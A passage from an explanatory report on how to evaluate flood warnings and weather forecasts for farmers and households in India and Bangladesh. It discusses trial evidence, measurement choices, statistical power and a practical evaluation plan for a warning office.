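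Medical spending is also hard to measure well because a few hospital stays can dominate an average. IDinsight gives no margins of error, and its surveyors reached about 79% of the sample. The comparison would be skewed if badly affected families were more likely to have moved away and this happened more often in one group than in the other.

IDinsight also quotes the researchers' estimate that each dollar spent on the programme saves households $12.14 to $36.43 in medical costs in a season of severe flooding. A funder needs the average over all seasons. Even if the volunteers saved households nothing in ordinary years, the lower figure would cover their cost if a severe season came at least once in 12 years, which is quite likely in north Bihar.

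Among the households with the worst flooding, those with volunteers scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on economic well-being and were less likely to draw on savings, mortgage assets, borrow or cut back on essentials. The gain is modest, and whether the comparison is fair depends on how the researchers measured flooding. It is fair if they used satellite images, but if they relied on households' own accounts, a family that had moved its grain in time might describe the same flood as milder and drop out of the worst-flooded group.

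Jagnani and Pande left open whether the system reduces property losses and saves lives. J-PAL described a three-year extension to study longer-term effects, and the registration gave July 2026 as the end of the trial. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published paper with the full results, and Jagnani lists the paper among his research without a journal. The published summaries also give no estimate of the burden of false alarms. Households with volunteers received several more alerts a season, and some households presumably moved animals unnecessarily.

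### Forecasts for farmers in Odisha and Telangana

The Odisha trial of recorded monsoon calls has a similar design. According to PxD, the researchers interviewed 1,007 farmers in blocks that received calls as well as texts, and 1,051 in blocks that received only texts. They asked whether farmers remembered, understood and used the forecast, and what they planted. Few evaluations cover these steps in the right order.

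It measures the calls, though, not the forecast. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record their trials, shows that the team planned to call the same farmers again for a second survey in February 2026, and perhaps add 2,000 more. To keep calls short, half would answer questions about inputs and spending, and the other half about crop damage, migration and work off the farm. All would report yields and sales. The trial was due to end in June 2026. As of early December, neither survey appears to have public results.

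A trial in the southern Indian state of Telangana tested a forecast against no forecast. Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues worked in 250 villages, where fewer than one farmer in ten got weather information from the government. In 100 villages, households received a forecast from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany about 40 days before the rains. It predicted that the monsoon was likely to start between 11 and 19 June and that a dry spell would follow. Households in another 100 villages received no forecast, and those in the last 50 were offered insurance.

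According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India*, the forecast moved farmers' expectations 27% closer to the predicted date. Their actions then depended on what they had expected before the forecast.

| The forecast monsoon was | Land under cultivation | Other changes | Profit (imprecise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later than the farmer expected | Down 22% | 31% less likely to add a crop | Down $341 |
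| About as expected | No change | No change | No change |
| Earlier than the farmer expected | Up 21% | 36% more likely to grow a cash crop | Up $493 |

The pattern is convincing because the two groups changed in opposite directions, as they should if farmers believed the forecast. An average over everyone would have hidden most of it, since the increases and decreases in land nearly cancel out. Welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations overall, mainly because food consumption per person was 7% higher, an increase of about 90 US cents a month.

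The profit figures deserve less weight. Severe floods hit the study area that season, and the estimates in the table leave out the farmers affected by them. This could bias the estimates, because farmers who planted more land had more that could flood. The forecast was also very accurate that year, while tests on the past 50 years suggest it is right about 73% of the time. A trial in a year when the forecast was wrong would probably have shown losses.

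The Innovation Commission counts six rigorous randomised trials of weather forecasts for farmers, five of which found that behaviour changed. In Pakistan, for instance, farmers were less likely to irrigate or spray pesticide when heavy rain was forecast. The exception is the Maharashtra trial mentioned earlier, by Fafchamps and Minten (2012), in which farmers may have overlooked the forecasts among other text messages. If so, the failure came at the first step, and the trial is not evidence that forecasts are useless to farmers who read them. The lack of behaviour change can't confirm this explanation on its own, which is another reason to measure each step.

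None of those six trials tested a flood warning. A farmer who uses a rain forecast badly may lose part of a crop, but she can use the next forecast better. Evidence that farmers respond to rain forecasts makes it more plausible that families respond to flood warnings, but doesn't establish it.

### Profits or decisions

In Telangana, farmers who learned from a forecast that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less and seem to have earned less that season. Aitken and colleagues, who built India's monsoon forecast, argue that one season's profits are the wrong measure of whether a forecast helped. Their argument rests on four propositions.

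Proposition 3 is about luck. Suppose the household beside Rampur's embankment, which can move its animals and grain for 1,000 taka and so save 8,000, hears that the chance of a flood is 80%. It moves. If the flood comes, the household is 7,000 taka better off than a similar one that heard nothing, and if it doesn't, 1,000 taka worse off. The average gain is

0.8 × 7,000 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 5,400 taka

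A trial in a single season will measure either the 7,000 or the −1,000, depending on the river, and never the 5,400. Interviewing more households only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. Aitken and colleagues accept that profits become a fair measure if researchers repeat the trial over enough years and regions to include good and bad luck in the right proportions.

The measured benefit of an advice service for farmers in Odisha depended heavily on the weather. The Innovation Commission reports that the service raised profits by $30 to $47 per farmer in areas with excess rain, but by only $4.50 to $13 on average. An evaluation of only the wet areas would have overstated the average benefit several times over.

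According to Proposition 4, a forecast can also help people while lowering their average income, because poor families have good reason to pay for safety. In Aitken and colleagues' example, a farmer faces drought one year in ten and can insure against it. Without insurance, she earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought. With insurance, she earns 81 and 16. Her well-being is the square root of her income, so the first few rupees matter much more to her than the last few.

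| What the farmer does | Average income | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Never insures | 90 | 9.0 |
| Always insures | 74.5 | 8.5 |
| Insures only when the forecast gives a 50% chance of drought | 89.7 | 9.3 |

The forecast gives that 50% chance of drought in one year out of five and rules out drought in the others. A farmer who follows it earns slightly less on average than if she never insured, but she is insured in every drought, so she never has a year with no income. An evaluator who looked only at her average income would conclude that the forecast had harmed her.

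Aitken and colleagues propose measuring decisions rather than profits. A farmer who understands a calibrated forecast changes her plans only if the new plan looks better to her, and because the probabilities are right, the new plan is better on average. Proposition 5 therefore states that the number of farmers who benefit from a forecast service is at least the average number who change a decision after one forecast. The true number may be higher, since a farmer who changes nothing this year may change a decision next year. Proposition 6 states that decisions are also the more sensitive measure. Profits depend on pests, prices and weather as well as on decisions, so researchers can detect an effect on decisions with fewer interviews, provided they can observe every decision that the forecast affects.

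This is a good argument against judging a forecast by one harvest, but it holds only under strict conditions. The forecast must be calibrated and include what farmers already know, and farmers must understand it. If any of these conditions fails, a harmful forecast can pass the test. In the earlier example, the household that needs a boat loses 1,400 taka on average when an overconfident model gives 40% for a true chance of 20%. Because the household changed its decision, it would count as benefiting under Proposition 5. So would a farmer who believed a forecast of 9% and left her field unprepared when the chance of rain was really 42%.

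People also change their minds for poor reasons. In the Karnataka games, Surendra and colleagues found that farmers staked less after a failed forecast, even though the odds of the next round were as stated. An evaluator who uses decisions as the measure therefore has to test the forecast's calibration first, and test people's understanding in the same survey as their decisions. Flood Hub's river probabilities have not yet passed a public calibration test, so evidence that families act on its alerts doesn't yet show that the alerts help them.

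Even when the conditions hold, Proposition 5 gives the number of people who benefit but not how much they benefit. A family that lifts a sack of rice onto a shelf counts the same as one that saves its buffaloes. A donor choosing between volunteers, early cash and a higher embankment needs to know the size of the benefit, so losses, debt and illness still have to be measured. Aitken and colleagues also have a stake in measuring decisions, because changes in decisions are easier to detect than changes in income, and a programme judged by decisions is more likely to look successful. That doesn't make the proofs wrong. The sensible course is to measure decisions to find out quickly whether a warning has any effect, and to record losses over several seasons to find out how much it helps.

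### When the flood can kill

One season's outcomes reveal even less about whether warnings prevent deaths, because deaths are rare. Kahn reported in Fortune (2020) that the worst floods in a quarter of a century killed more than 130 people in Bihar in 2019. Even if all of them had lived among the 3.6 million people in the trial panchayats, which is very unlikely, IDinsight would have found only about one death in the 5,582 households it surveyed, which contain perhaps 31,000 people.

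Counting every death in all 319 panchayats would not show whether the volunteers saved lives either. Under the same generous assumption, each group would have had about 65 deaths without volunteers. If volunteers prevented a quarter of the deaths in their group, the totals would be 65 and 49, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Researchers would need data from many such seasons to be confident that the volunteers had saved anyone.

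The argument for measuring decisions instead is weaker when lives are at risk, for three reasons. First, it assumes that people weigh a probability and choose for themselves, but many flood warnings are orders. If a family leaves because a policeman told them to, that doesn't show they thought leaving was the better choice. Second, understanding is harder, since a person can grasp a 5% chance of a flood without any idea of how likely that flood is to drown someone. Third, a warning can change a family's decision and leave them less safe, for example if they set off by boat at night in fast water instead of climbing onto the roof.

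Among people whose homes flooded, evaluators can measure the share who had reached a safe place before the water came. This is a better measure than decisions or deaths, because reaching safety is common enough to measure in one bad season and is clearly good whatever the family's preferences. It leaves out the burden on people who left homes that stayed dry, so evaluators should report that too. For cattle, grain and seed, where families have good reasons to differ, the decision-based measure is still better.

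### Why flood trials need so many villages

Households in one panchayat resemble each other. They hear the same loudspeaker and stand in the same water, so a tenth interview there reveals less than a first interview somewhere else. Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if neighbours are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. With *m* households per panchayat, a sample of *N* households is worth only

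*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Jagnani and Pande planned to interview 5,000 households in 319 panchayats, or about 16 in each. If ρ is 0.1, which is an assumption, those 5,000 are worth about 2,000. J-PAL's later description of the sample, with 20 households in each panchayat, makes 6,380 households, worth about 2,200. The extra 1,380 interviews add the equivalent of about 170.

Many panchayats then see no flood, and a household that stayed dry can't show whether a warning limits damage. The table gives the smallest difference between the two groups that a trial with 5,000 interviews would have an 80% chance of detecting, assuming that half of the comparison households take the action being measured and that ρ is 0.1.

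| Panchayats that flood | Households interviewed there | Worth, as independent households | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 319 | 5,000 | 2,030 | 6 percentage points |
| One in three | 1,670 | 680 | 11 points |
| One in ten | 500 | 200 | 20 points |

In a quiet year, volunteers could raise the share of families who save their animals from 50% to 60%, and the trial would probably not detect the change. For flood damage, ρ may well be far above 0.1 because a whole village tends to flood together, which would make effects even harder to detect. The early Bihar results came from 634 households in 119 panchayats, equivalent to about 440 independent households. That sample could reliably detect only differences of 13 percentage points or more, so it could show that volunteers deliver more alerts but not much about what the alerts do.

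The cash trials by Christian and colleagues avoided part of this problem because the money went out only when a flood was coming, so researchers didn't spend their budget on dry villages. A warning trial can similarly survey everyone briefly before the season and return only to places that had a flood or a warning. Researchers must choose those places by gauges or satellite images, not by where volunteers were busy, or the two groups will no longer be comparable.

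Warnings also reach people in the comparison group, because loudspeakers can be heard across panchayat boundaries and people telephone their relatives. This makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. It happens less with larger units, such as Odisha's blocks, but there are fewer of them to compare.

Withholding warnings also raises an ethical problem, since few officials would agree to leave villages without a warning they could have given. The Bihar design avoids this problem by sending phone alerts to everybody, but as a result it does not test the forecast. The trial that GiveDirectly planned in Bangladesh, which Rest of World described, could have measured the effect of the warning itself by comparing its warning-only group with the group that would receive nothing.

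Some researchers ask people to imagine receiving a warning. *Valuing the economic impact of river floods and early flood warning* estimated what households on the Jamuna flood plain lost in 2016, what they spent on preparing, and what three or eight days' notice would have been worth to them. This method is cheap and useful for setting priorities, but it measures what people expect to do with a warning rather than what they actually do. The study also found that most of the households received no early warning at all, so warnings had to reach more people before anyone could observe how they responded.

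### A plan for a warning office

Suppose a district office, or a charity working with it, serves 60 flood-prone panchayats and can train volunteers for only 30 of them this year. It should hold a public lottery to choose the 30 and promise the rest volunteers next year. Everyone keeps the phone alerts and official warnings they already have. The lottery withholds nothing, since the office couldn't serve all 60 this year. It also gives a fair comparison for one season at no extra cost.

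Before launch, the office needs four things:

- A list of past floods in each panchayat, from district relief records, set against the forecasts for the same dates. This shows precision and recall locally, and with enough forecasts, calibration.
- A baseline survey of 600 adults. Ten in each of the 60 panchayats are worth about 316 independent people, while 20 in each of 30 are worth about 207. The survey should ask what people own, what it costs them to move it, how long that takes, and how they heard of the last flood.
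- A test of the message on a few dozen people, as described earlier.
- One main outcome, written down and registered before the season. For example, of the households that flooded, the share that had moved people and animals to safety before the water arrived.

The office should log each warning's forecast probability, when it went out, and when each volunteer began to pass it on. Within a week after a warning expires, interviewers should talk to five adults in each warned panchayat, in both lottery groups. Earlier interviews would themselves spread the warning and spoil the comparison between the groups.

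| Step | What to ask | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Received | "Did you hear that the river might rise? When, and from whom?" | A time early enough to act |
| Understood | "What might have happened, where, and by when? How many times out of ten?" | The right event, place and period, and a number close to the one in the message |
| Believed | "When you heard it, how likely did you think it was that water would reach your house?" | An answer near the true chance for that house. A higher one is not better |
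| Acted | "What did you do because of it? What did it cost you, in money and days?" | Actions people name without prompting |
| Better off | "What did you lose, and what did you get out in time?" | Losses in both groups, asked again a month later, when debts and illness show |

After a false alarm, the interviewers should ask the same questions, because the costs matter as much as the response. They should record, for example, what a family paid for a boat even though no flood came. They should also ask whether people regard the warning as a mistake. At the next warning, the office can compare the share of people who act in panchayats that had the false alarm with the share in similar panchayats that didn't.

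To find floods that residents weren't warned about, a person who doesn't deliver the alerts should telephone all 60 panchayat offices each month, ask whether water entered any homes, and check the answers against satellite images. If they find one, someone should visit within two weeks to find out why the warning failed. The forecast may have been too low, the probability may have stayed just under the warning threshold, or a volunteer with a flat battery may not have passed the alert on. The visitor should also ask whether people had taken the lack of an alert to mean that they were safe.

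All these results should be broken down by sex, literacy and phone ownership, because an average can improve while the people at greatest risk see no change. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Share of adults | Received the warning in time |
|---|---|---|
| Own a phone and can read | 45% | 80% |
| Own a phone, can't read | 20% | 60% |
| No phone, can read | 15% | 50% |
| No phone, can't read | 20% | 20% |

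The average is about 60%. A better text message that reached 95% of the first group would raise it to 66% but would not help the last group.

Whether the office can detect such gaps depends on how it chooses whom to interview. Interviewers who ask for the head of the household will mostly hear from men, so they should list the adults and pick one at random. They should ask people to read a short sentence aloud, since many who can't read won't admit it. They should also record whether each person has a smartphone, has a basic phone, shares someone else's phone or has no phone. A telephone survey would leave out people with no phone and people on islands without electricity, such as Jamira in the Jamuna, so some interviews have to be in person.

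Small groups need extra interviews. If 80 of the 600 adults are women who can't read and have no phone, a percentage estimated for that group has a margin of error of up to 11 points either way. The office could interview 200 such women instead and give each less weight in the overall average, so the group counts only for its true share.

Finally, the office should decide in advance which results would make it change its plans. It might add door-to-door visits if fewer than half of the people without phones hear a warning in time, rewrite the message if fewer than two-thirds can repeat the chance it gives, and spend the money for volunteers differently if, after three seasons, flooded households with volunteers save no more than those without. Wherever it publishes that one group was "more likely" to do something, it should also give the figure for each lottery group, so that readers can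 see whether a 28% rise in a village was from 50% to 64% or from 5% to just over 6%.
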